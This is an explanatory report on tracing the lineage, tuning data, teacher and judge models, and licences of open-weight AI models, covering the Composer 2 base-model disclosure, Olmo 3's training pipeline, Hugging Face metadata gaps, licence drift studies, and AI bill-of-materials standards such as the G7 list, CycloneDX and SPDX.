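# Tracing the Alignment Data, Teacher Models and Fine-Tuning Steps Behind Open-Weight AI Models

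## How an open model is made and what there is to trace

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. The publisher may or may not release the training data as well. Training a language model from scratch costs millions of dollars, so most developers start from weights that somebody else has trained. They train the model further on new examples, attach a small add-on, blend two models into one, or compress the result until it fits on a laptop. The new model is called a derivative, and the model it came from directly is its parent. The chain of parents is the model's lineage, which begins with the base model, and each step from a parent to a child is one hop. Anyone can add more hops, and many people publish the results on the Hugging Face Hub (the Hub), the largest public repository of open models and datasets.

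A weight file is a very long table of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone who made it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described a model as something that can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. The committees are arguing against American reliance on Chinese models, but the technical point holds for models from any country. The best-known example had just come from one of the companies they asked for documents.

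### Composer 2

On March 19, 2026, Anysphere, the company behind the AI code editor Cursor, released Composer 2, a programming model that customers can use only through Cursor's own products. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, the company credited the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more raw text or code, but the company did not name the model it started from.

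According to VentureBeat, a developer posting as Fynn found the answer within hours by sending the editor's network traffic through a local proxy, a program that sits between an application and its server and lets the user read what passes. One outgoing request contained the model's internal name, `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning. Composer 1.5, the previous version, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. VentureBeat's account is easier to believe because it includes the method and the identifier, but both may be partly right.

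Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power used to make Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) gives the same figure, while The Decoder reports it as a quarter of the pretraining. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and wrote that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The statement rules out theft but doesn't settle whether Cursor owed it to its users to credit Kimi. VentureBeat raised the possibility that Cursor had at first missed an attribution requirement in Kimi's licence.

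Robinson's one-quarter figure measures electricity and chips, and a developer can use a great deal of both while changing the weights only slightly. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) mentions that the changes from each step of reinforcement learning were small enough to compress to "a handful of gigabytes", for a model with about a trillion parameters. So the figure doesn't show that Composer 2 is one-quarter Kimi in any sense that bears on its behaviour. Test scores don't indicate parentage either. On Cursor's internal benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3.

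Cursor did name the base model in its technical report, which came out later in March. It had compared candidates on internal tests of coding knowledge and picked Kimi K2.5. The report gives much less detail about the training data. The continued pretraining used "a large code-dominated data mix", with no dataset named, and the reinforcement learning used coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it disclosed the base from the start. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, describes it as the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a review by deeplearning.ai, still lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as "undisclosed".

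The origin of a widely used model came out because someone forgot to rename a string. Even after people knew the base model, they knew almost nothing about what Cursor had trained it to do. The base can still matter commercially. By November, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor might drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

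### From raw text to a finished model

Olmo 3 is the best guide to the steps that Cursor left vague, because its makers published nearly everything. It is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. The details below are mostly about the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

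In **pretraining**, the first stage, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Olmo 3 was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text, then on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. The result is the base model. Most developers publish only the weights from this stage and perhaps a general description of the data, while the Allen Institute publishes the data itself.

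Even at this stage, the team used other models. To make exercises for the long-document phase, it had one of its older models, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, write questions and summaries about passages from scientific papers. A base model's training data may therefore already include text that another model wrote.

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) continues the training on prompts paired with good answers, which teaches the model to respond to requests instead of only continuing text. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.25 million such examples. People wrote or collected many of the prompts, but models generated the answers, mainly QwQ-32B (from Alibaba's Qwen team) and DeepSeek R1. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. This stage leaves a dataset to trace, if the developer publishes it.

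The Olmo team also removed answers that mentioned other model developers, and reasoning that had too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. This filtering is routine, because developers don't want their model to introduce itself by a competitor's name. It also removes the most obvious signs of which teacher models were used. The published Olmo 3 paper makes up for that loss, but a developer who filtered the data the same way and published nothing would leave an investigator much weaker evidence.

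**Preference tuning** trains the model to favor answers that were judged better. It requires a preference dataset, in which each prompt has two or more answers and a judgment between them. In the older method, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It adjusts the main model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before the tuning.

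The Olmo 3 team trained Olmo 3 Think with DPO on 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer, and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The team assumed that the larger model would do better, so no person or model compared the two answers. In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter version, imitating the preferred answers lowered the average test score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on both sets of answers raised it to 72.9. The gain came from the contrast between the answers. Qwen3 0.6B therefore helped to shape Olmo 3 by supplying answers to move away from, though a list of the models that Olmo 3 imitated would omit it.

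**Reinforcement learning** was the last stage. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program scored mathematics by comparing the result with a known solution, and a set of test cases scored code. A judge model, again Qwen3 32B, gave each open-ended chat answer a score between 0 and 1. The team released the roughly 105,000 prompts. The first version of Olmo 3 Think 32B stopped after 750 steps. The team then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. If a developer publishes only the finished weights, readers have no file from this stage that identifies the judge.

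### What other people do to it afterwards

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can repeat the later stages of training on their own data. The result, called a fine-tune, is the most straightforward kind of derivative, though other modifications take less compute.

An adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In the most common type, LoRA, the developer trains two thin matrices B and A for each large matrix W in the parent, and the model computes with W + BA in place of W. The adapter file holds only B and A, so it's useless without the right parent, and its publisher has a strong reason to name that parent. But someone can also add BA to W, upload the result as a complete model, and not mention the parent.

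Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. It requires very little computing and no training data. The Olmo team made its final SFT checkpoint by taking a weighted average of two of its own checkpoints, which it had trained with different settings. On the Hub, hobbyists merge models from unrelated publishers, so a merged model can have several parents, each with its own tuning data, and the merged weights contain no record of which models were used.

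Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers. Neither requires new training data, although developers sometimes retrain the model a little to recover lost performance.

The public trace of all this is mostly a few lines at the top of the model card, the description page that accompanies a model on the Hub. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a `base_model` field for the parent or parents, along with fields for the datasets and the licence. The uploader can specify how the model relates to its parent (fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version); otherwise, the Hub tries to infer it. Hugging Face recommends putting quantized copies in a separate repository that links to the original through `base_model`. Filling in any of this is voluntary, and Hugging Face's course for developers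 notes that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

### Three things to trace

The narrowest question about a model's origins is whether it started from a copy of another model's weights, and if so, whose. People asked this about Composer 2. A good answer gives the whole chain of models, including any merges, because a flaw or a licence condition can enter at any step.

The second thing to trace is the tuning data, the examples and preferences that turned a text predictor into an assistant with particular behaviors. Two models with the same base can differ widely because of their tuning data. The Olmo team published its datasets, but these also have to be traced further back, because many of the prompts came from earlier collections, which other groups had assembled from still earlier ones.

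A model's dependencies are the models and datasets that shaped it, whether or not anyone copied their weights. They include models used to teach it or to filter and judge its training data. Olmo 3 has many dependencies that a family tree based only on weights would miss. The Allen Institute trained its base model from scratch, so its weights don't descend from another developer's model, but its dependencies include QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and two sizes of Qwen3. The team also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write test cases for deciding which programming answers to keep in the data, and ran chat prompts through a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model to find and discard those that were too easy or too hard. Several of these models have teachers of their own. For example, Ettinger and colleagues attribute the strength of the small Qwen3 models mainly to distillation from Qwen's largest one.

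Composer 2 is nearly the opposite case. Its parent model is publicly known, but its data has only a one-line description. Cursor describes rewards for coding style and communication but does not identify what did the scoring.

### Declared, inferred and attested evidence

Declared evidence is what the publisher says in a model card, technical report or blog post. It is easy to gather and can cover all three questions, but it is only as reliable as the publisher's memory and candour. Cursor's launch post, for example, contained no false statement about the base model but didn't mention it.

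Inferred evidence comes from tests that an outsider runs on the model, such as comparing its weights with those of a suspected parent or checking whether its answers share another model's quirks. These tests don't need the publisher's cooperation, but they give only a probability, and the tester usually has to suspect a particular model first. The string that Fynn found is closer to an accidental declaration than to a test result, because it was a label that Cursor's staff had typed for internal use, and they could have typed anything. If they had renamed it, outsiders would have had only Composer 2's outputs to test, since Cursor does not publish the weights.

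Attested evidence is a signed record, made during training, that links specific data and starting weights to the resulting model. Neither Composer 2's documentation nor the much fuller Olmo 3 release includes such a record. The Allen Institute's account of Olmo 3 is also a declaration, though an unusually checkable one, because anyone with the hardware can rerun a stage and compare the results. Ettinger and colleagues put the full process for the 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. Few auditors could spend that much to confirm one model's history, and a signed record would make the rerun unnecessary.

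## What the model hub records about parents and licences

Most declared evidence about open models comes from the YAML metadata at the top of the model card, which the uploader types or a software library fills in automatically. YAML is a plain-text format that programs can read. The metadata can name the model's parent, datasets and licence, and a field called `new_version` can point to its successor. An uploader whose licence isn't on the standard list can enter `other`, with a name and a link. Hugging Face documents no field for a teacher, a filter or a judge, so even complete metadata for Olmo 3 would omit most of its dependencies.

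The Hub uses these entries to link each child's page to its parent, and anyone can look up a model's declared fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. To build a whole family tree, researchers download the entries for every model and connect each child to its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) shows the tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 147 models over five generations. IBM's own model had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Other lineages on the Hub run to nearly 40 generations.

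### Blank and wrong entries

If an uploader leaves `base_model` blank, the Hub shows no parent, and the model looks as if it was trained from scratch. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving storage by compressing related models together, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the Hub in March 2026 and found usable base-model information in only 25.8% of them. Popular models did better, but more than half of the most-downloaded fifth still had none. Some blanks are correct because the model really was trained from scratch, but there can't be many of these, since by the paper's count fine-tuned models make up 99.6% of the total.

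Hugging Face once organized a sprint in which volunteers proposed missing entries, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Its staff member davanstrien also proposed one for a single model in *Add base_model metadata*, and the model's publisher accepted the change. Adding entries by hand works when somebody knows the parent and the publisher agrees, but it is slow for a site with nearly three million models.

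Nobody has to verify an entry either. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy metadata from another repository, or edit it in ways that break the record of a model's true lineage. Someone who copies an old card for a new model can give that model the wrong parent, and the Hub will list it alongside models that were actually derived from that parent.

When the field is blank, investigators can check the repository's configuration file. Many of these files have an entry called `_name_or_path`, which may hold the name of the model that the developer loaded before training. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives the example of a property-listing model whose parent appears only there. But the entry may instead be a folder on the developer's own computer, so the study treats it as a candidate that still needs checking. Like the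 string that exposed Composer 2, the entry is a label left behind by software tools.

The written part of the card may also name the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 links between derivatives and their bases, nearly all of them fine-tunes, with the YAML block removed from the cards. A simple program collected the model names in the remaining text and guessed the first one. It was right about 54% of the time and did nearly as well overall as a machine-learning method that used the whole network of links. The test covered only derivatives with a known base, though, so it doesn't show how often a card with a blank field names the parent in prose.

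The links that people do declare are informative. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) predicted models' answers to benchmark questions by averaging the results of their declared relatives. Across a varied set of models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with actual performance, against 0.26 for a method that used the models' size, architecture and type. The main problem with a family tree built from the Hub is therefore missing links, though an unknown number of the declared links are wrong.

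### What the declared trees show

Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and treated it as a kind of DNA. They compared the terms in each model's metadata, such as its task, language and licence, and gave more weight to rare terms. This part of the study used only fine-tuning links. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings, meaning two fine-tunes of one parent, resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes from parent to child were random, siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent. They conclude that fine-tuning changes models' traits in consistent directions.

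However, the study compared descriptions of the models, not their weights or behaviour. Two people who fine-tune a model with the same library will get similar automatic tags. Both children also carry a tag naming the parent, which the parent's own metadata would not normally include. If the comparison included that tag, siblings would look alike even if their training had nothing in common.

Derivatives also tend to have less written documentation than their parents. About 67% of all models have a card. Where parent and child both have one, the parent's is about twice as long on average, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain the phrase "automatically generated" or a variant of it. Laufer and colleagues found those phrases only in fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that they come from the training libraries. Auditors who look at a card to learn what a fine-tuner changed will therefore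 often find boilerplate.

These figures count an abandoned experiment the same as a model with millions of users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) instead weights models by downloads, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The full dataset covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Because the Hub's own metadata was too incomplete, the researchers paid people to read the documentation of 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models account for about half of all downloads.

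In that sample, 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models made by continued pretraining and 4% to quantized models. Long chains are common on the Hub, but models with two or more rounds of derivation accounted for only 7% of downloads. The all-time figures probably understate how much quantization matters now, since its share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three organizations that mostly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of recent downloads. Someone who thinks they are using DeepSeek or Qwen may well have a copy from one of these intermediaries, which adds another step to the model's lineage.

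The annotators also checked whether each model's developer had named its training data and made it public. For derivatives, they considered only the data used in the derivation. The share of downloads going to models whose data was both named and public fell from 79.3% in the period up to 2022 to 39.8% in 2025. Over the same period, the share going to models with no documented licence rose from 17.3% to 31.2%. Both trends are among the most popular models, which one would expect to be the best documented.

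### How licences drift

Some open models have permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use as long as the user keeps the notices. Others have more restrictive licences, such as Google's Gemma licence, which forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's capabilities automatically, but the parent's licence terms reach the next user only if the uploader restates them.

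Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels on 320,065 parent-child links and found a change on 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. When they put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, 84% of the changes followed that order. Gemma, Llama and other restrictive licences were near the start, and permissive licences were towards the end, along with copyleft ones, which require derivatives to stay under the same terms. Gemma labels most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Some uploaders may have had permission for this, but the labels alone don't show whether they did.

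Licence restrictions also often disappear between datasets and models, and between models and applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models, and from models to applications on GitHub. Only 20.7% of non-commercial dataset licences stayed non-commercial on the models. At the next step, 35.5% of links from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. They count these as violations, which seems hasty. As they acknowledge, an application's code can have a different licence from the model inside it if the developer also includes the model's terms. Whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it is a harder legal question, and these figures don't measure whether licence terms carry over from one model to another.

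Even a correct licence label may not meet the licence's terms. MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text, and a repository with `license: mit` in its metadata but no licence file doesn't include it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 permissively labelled models that had named training datasets and were in use in GitHub projects. They found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice.

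### The governance horizon

Most of these studies look at one step at a time. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how much evidence is left after several steps. The team collected 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between models. Their software searched the metadata first, then the text of the model cards, then the repository names, where an ending such as `-GGUF` usually means a quantized copy.

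To check the links, the audit had GPT-5 read 417 repositories and list the parents itself. With the sample weighted to represent the whole Hub, GPT-5 agreed with 94.2% of the parents that the software had found, and the software had found 93.8% of those that GPT-5 listed. The software did worse on models for which GPT-5 found no parent, assigning one to about three in ten of them. Neither GPT-5 nor the software could find a parent that nobody had mentioned. The audit also leaves out datasets, so it misses any terms that came with text written by another model.

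Next, Xu and colleagues looked for licences that restrict harmful uses, such as weapons, surveillance or malware. A program scored each licence text for prohibitions and the harms they covered. If a repository had only a recognized licence label, the program used that licence's standard text. This method is lenient because it doesn't require the licence file that Jewitt and colleagues found missing. The researchers identified 1,916 models with such restrictions and no parent, and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten hops.

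#### How long restrictions stay visible

The simpler of their two measures is retention, the share of descendants whose own public licence still contains restrictions on use. A child with an MIT label counts as a loss, and so does a child with no licence at all. Retention falls along a curve that closely fits exponential decay with a half-life of 1.31 hops:

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

Here h is the number of hops from the source. On the fitted curve, 59% of descendants still show the restriction after one hop, 35% after two and 20% after three. Three hops is a short chain, such as when one person fine-tunes a restricted model, another merges the fine-tune with a different model, and an intermediary quantizes the merge. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all lose restrictions in broadly the same way, though at different speeds.

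Laufer and colleagues report that licences change on 15% of links. This figure may sound much milder because it includes links from permissive parents, which have no restrictions to lose.

#### How many models an outsider can audit

Xu and colleagues' other measure is the auditable share, the proportion of descendants for which an outsider can tell from public documents what terms apply. A model is not auditable if its own licence or any ancestor's is missing or unrecognized. A merge of restricted and permissive parents is also not auditable if there is too little evidence to resolve the conflict.

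A child model with a clear MIT label can be auditable even if its parent's licence banned military use. The study counts that child as a loss of retention, but it remains auditable because its label is clear enough to show the contradiction with the parent's terms. Replacing a restriction with an explicit permissive licence therefore lowers the auditable share less than leaving the licence blank.

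The auditable share drops from 1 at the source to 0.38 after one hop, rises above 0.5 at some points between hops two and four, then falls to 0.26 at hop six and 0.09 at hop seven. Each depth contains different models, so the rise doesn't mean that anyone restored lost documents. The share may rise because the first hop includes many fine-tunes that nobody built on, while models with children of their own are more likely to have a decent model card.

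The two measures also use different samples, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Retention counts every pairing of a source with a descendant, whereas the auditable share counts each descendant once and starts only from sources with no parent. This may explain why retention on the fitted curve is 59% after one hop when the auditable share is just 38%.

Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first hop at which the auditable share is 0.20 or less, which is hop seven. The horizon changes little with a cutoff of 0.10 (still seven hops) or 0.30 (six), but at 0.40 it drops to one hop. A seven-hop horizon makes the situation sound better than it is, because most descendants are within the first few hops and an outsider already can't determine the terms for 62% of the models one hop from a source. The horizon also doesn't end anyone's legal duties, since a restriction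 may still bind a user who can no longer find it.

Merges with both restrictive and unrestrictive parents ended up with a permissive licence slightly more often than merges with only restrictive parents (6.6% against 4.5%). Differences in the age of the models could explain part of that gap.

### Would better rules on the Hub help?

Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if the Hub filled in missing licences. Under an inheritance rule, a model with no stated licence takes on the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, the model also inherits terms, but if there are none to inherit, the Hub requires a definite licence and treats the model as restricted by default. They ran each simulation 500 times, applying the rule to a random selection of the models with no stated licence.

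| Share of blank licences reached | Average horizon with inheritance | Average horizon with mandatory declaration |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 7 hops | 7 hops |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 |

Inheritance has almost no effect until it covers nearly every model, because one ancestor with no recorded terms leaves every model below it in doubt. At 75% coverage, results depend heavily on which models the rule covers. The horizon ranges from 7 to over 30 hops with inheritance, and from 8 to over 30 with mandatory declaration. A third design, which passed terms down only if all the ancestors agreed, performed almost the same as inheritance.

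Inheritance also fails completely for what Xu and colleagues call orphan lineages, because neither the root nor any later ancestor has stated terms to copy, however strictly the Hub enforces the rule. Mandatory declaration solves this by requiring terms to be stated. In this simulation, every descendant comes from at least one source with known restrictions, so an orphan lineage can affect a model only when the model has another parent, as in a merge. That probably explains why even the inheritance rule passes 30 hops at full enforcement. The difference between the policies could be larger across the rest of the Hub, where whole trees may have no stated terms.

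The simulation measures whether a model has a licence answer, but it can't check whether that answer is correct. If an orphan root's author meant to allow any use, labelling it restricted makes the whole lineage auditable but gives it the wrong licence information. A real requirement would also encourage hurried uploaders to choose any option that lets them complete the form. Mandatory declaration would be useful for the first few hops, where a missing licence is often an oversight and the author may still be reachable, but it would not identify the parent model.

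### Does software do better?

Xu and colleagues compare the Hub with PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, and conclude that the collapse is specific to how people reuse open-weight models rather than a general feature of open ecosystems. An obvious explanation is that a Python program may not run if its author leaves a required package out of the file the installer reads, while a fine-tuned model works just as well with a blank `base_model` field.

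The data support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. For PyPI, the researchers measured copyleft strength rather than restrictions on harmful use or the auditable share. They scored each licence from 1 for the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, to 0 for MIT. Starting from GPL packages, they averaged the scores of the packages that depended on them, directly or through others. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one hop, 0.42 after two, 0.32 after three and 0.30 after four. So software also lost much of its restrictiveness at the first hop, but the average then levelled off, while retention on the Hub kept falling.

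The average even rose to 0.42 at hop five and 0.78 at hop six. Xu and colleagues dismiss the hop-six figure as statistically indistinguishable from the plateau, but their own 95% interval for it, 0.70 to 0.87, is well above the earlier values. Only 80 packages are at that depth, so the rise may just reflect an unusual group. Still, it suggests that the averages depend on which packages are at each distance as well as on whether terms survive.

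More seriously, the PyPI analysis excludes packages without a recognizable licence, and missing licences are the main reason models on the Hub become impossible to audit. Xu and colleagues say they excluded these packages because they are rare, but a study by Wu and colleagues, cited in Jewitt and colleagues' audit of permissive licences, found incomplete licensing in 13.43% of PyPI packages. Depending on a package also differs from fine-tuning a model, which creates a modified copy of it. The comparison shows that copyleft terms don't disappear entirely among software packages with known licences, but it can't show that an auditor could follow those terms further on PyPI than on the Hub.

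Jewitt and colleagues provide better support for the claim because they applied the same test to models and applications. In the permissively licensed chains they studied, 74.2% of GitHub applications had the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of models. These figures cover only a project's own licence, not whether it passed on notices from the work it was built on. But when a model came with a complete licence and notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice.

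## Bills of materials for software and for AI

Companies may not know every component of the software they sell, just as people who download models may not know how those models were made. A program usually includes packages from other developers, and those packages include further packages. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components and the relations between them. An AIBOM, also called an SBOM for AI, extends the list to models, datasets and training. It has more fields than the metadata on the Hub, but it is still declared evidence.

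### What an SBOM lists

An SBOM lists each component's name, version and producer. Names are often ambiguous, so it also gives at least one identifier that a program can look up in databases, such as lists of known security flaws. A hash, which is a short string computed from a file's contents, lets the recipient check that their copy matches the one the SBOM describes. The SBOM also records which components depend on which, so if a program includes library B, and B includes library C, the recipient can see that C came in through B.

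When researchers find a flaw in a software component, a company can search its software bills of materials (SBOMs) for that component instead of asking every supplier. If the SBOMs are complete, a product whose SBOM doesn't list the component is safe from that flaw. Companies also use SBOMs to check licences.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the first US baseline for a software bill of materials (SBOM) in 2021. It had seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the list and timestamp. On July 29, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries replaced it with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which has 17 fields. The ten new ones include the licence, the hash and a digital signature by the SBOM's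 author. Another records at what stage the author made the list, such as before or after the developer built the program.

The old baseline required only top-level dependencies, while the new one covers components at every level. Authors must also say whether missing information is unknown to them or being withheld. The Hub would benefit from the same rule, since readers can't tell why a `base_model` field is empty.

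Another change makes the new baseline less useful for tracing models. CISA now defines a dependency as a component that is "necessary for the operation of the other". A LoRA adapter's parent counts, but once someone merges the adapter into the parent's weights, the parent is no longer necessary and no longer counts. Teacher and judge models don't count either. A footnote treats code copied from another project as a dependency, and one could argue that copied weights are similar, but CISA doesn't extend the footnote to weights. It adds no fields for AI and refers readers to separate guidance from the G7.

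### The G7 list for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* in May 2026. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. The guidance is voluntary, and its 50 elements supplement those in an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | Contents |
|---|---:|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself: author, tool, date, signature |
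| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, lineage, training and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that the system runs on |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and figures such as uptime |

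The guidance puts lineage under "model description" in the models cluster, together with the model's capabilities and known weaknesses. Its examples of lineage are the predecessor that a developer fine-tuned, models used for distillation, and known derivatives. Unlike the Hub's metadata, a complete SBOM for AI would therefore name a model's teachers. But the parent and the teachers go in the same descriptive element, and the SBOM's author doesn't have to say which is which.

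"Model producer" can have several entries, such as the company that pretrained the model and the one that fine-tuned it, so an SBOM for Composer 2 could name both Moonshot and Anysphere. CISA's July document allows only one producer per component, so Moonshot would appear only if Kimi K2.5 were listed as a separate component.

"Model training properties" covers training methods, such as DPO, but not which model supplied the rewards in reinforcement learning. Qwen3 32B scored Olmo 3's chat answers during training, and those scores were used to train Olmo 3 directly rather than to label a dataset, so Qwen3 32B has no obvious place on the list.

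A judge model that labels a preference dataset fits better. "Dataset provenance" covers where the data came from, how it was cleaned and labelled, and how any synthetic data was made. "Dataset dependency relationship" covers the software used to create the dataset, such as labelling and filtering tools, and any earlier dataset that it largely derives from. An author could name the judge under either heading, but could also write "labelled automatically" and reasonably claim to have filled in the element.

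The guidance calls for hashes of both models and datasets. A hash identifies exact copies, but quantizing a model or training it further changes its hash, so searching by hash won't find derivatives.

In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs, and Nick Leiserson make two main criticisms of the G7 list. They argue that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a baseline. This seems unfair, since CISA's minimum elements don't create new requirements either. They argue more convincingly that elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two organizations could fill them in quite differently. Their own proposal has 21 fields. It treats a model's lineage as ready for routine use, but puts the lineage and processing history of datasets among the fields that need more work. The processing history would cover judges and filters.

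### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 guidance lists what to record but doesn't specify a file format. Two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, are widely used. CycloneDX came from OWASP, a software security community, and Ecma International published version 1.7 as an international standard, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). SPDX is a Linux Foundation project.

A CycloneDX file is mainly a list of components, which can be software, models or datasets. The worked example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes a fictional text-to-speech model. The model's parent is listed in a field called `pedigree.ancestors`, with links to the parent's own bill of materials. The training dataset is a separate component that the model's entry refers to. The format can also describe how a component was made, as a series of steps called a formulation. A publisher can put the formulation in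 a separate file and give fewer people access to it. Authors can also label the completeness of parts of a list as complete, incomplete or unknown.

SPDX puts more of the information into the links between elements. A file describes a set of elements and connects them with relations from a fixed vocabulary, so it might state that model A is `descendantOf` model B and was `trainedOn` dataset C. The version 3.0.1 vocabulary, listed in full in SPDX's *RelationshipType*, has no relation for distillation, judging or filtering, though someone writing a file can fall back on `usesTool` or on `other`, which means only that two things have some connection. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the release candidate for the next version expands the vocabulary from 59 relations to 76. The SPDX project warns that it may still change or remove features before the final release.

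SPDX requires very little of this information. SPDX's *AI*, the part of the specification for AI systems, requires each AI package to have exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence. A record can therefore follow the rules without naming a parent model or a dataset. The declared licence is the one that came with the package, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies. This distinction would help with the licence drift on the Hub, because the author could record a child model's permissive label as declared and its parent's stricter terms as concluded.

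### An entry for a DPO-tuned model

Suppose a developer downloads an open chat model with 7 billion parameters and tunes it with DPO on 60,000 prompts from an older public dataset. A larger model writes two answers to each prompt and a judge model picks the better one. Before any of this, a filter model has discarded the prompts that it classed as unsafe. The core of the CycloneDX entry would look like this:

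```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "helper-7b-dpo",
  "version": "1.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "open-7b-chat",
        "version": "2.1"
      }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "preference-pairs-60k" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The last reference points to a separate entry for the preference dataset. The parent model and the dataset have their own fields, but most of the developer's other choices don't fit the available fields as well.

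| Fact to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name, version and hash | Field | Field |
| Parent | `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf` |
| Preference dataset | `datasets` | `trainedOn` |
| Use of DPO | Free text | Free text |
| Source of the prompts | Ancestor of the dataset, with free text to explain that it supplied only prompts | `descendantOf`, with the same explanation |
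| Model that wrote the answers | Free text, or a step in the formulation | `generates`, from the model to the dataset |
| Judge model | Free text, or a step in the formulation | `usesTool`, with its role in free text |
| Filter model | Free text, or a step in the formulation | `usesTool`, with its role in free text |
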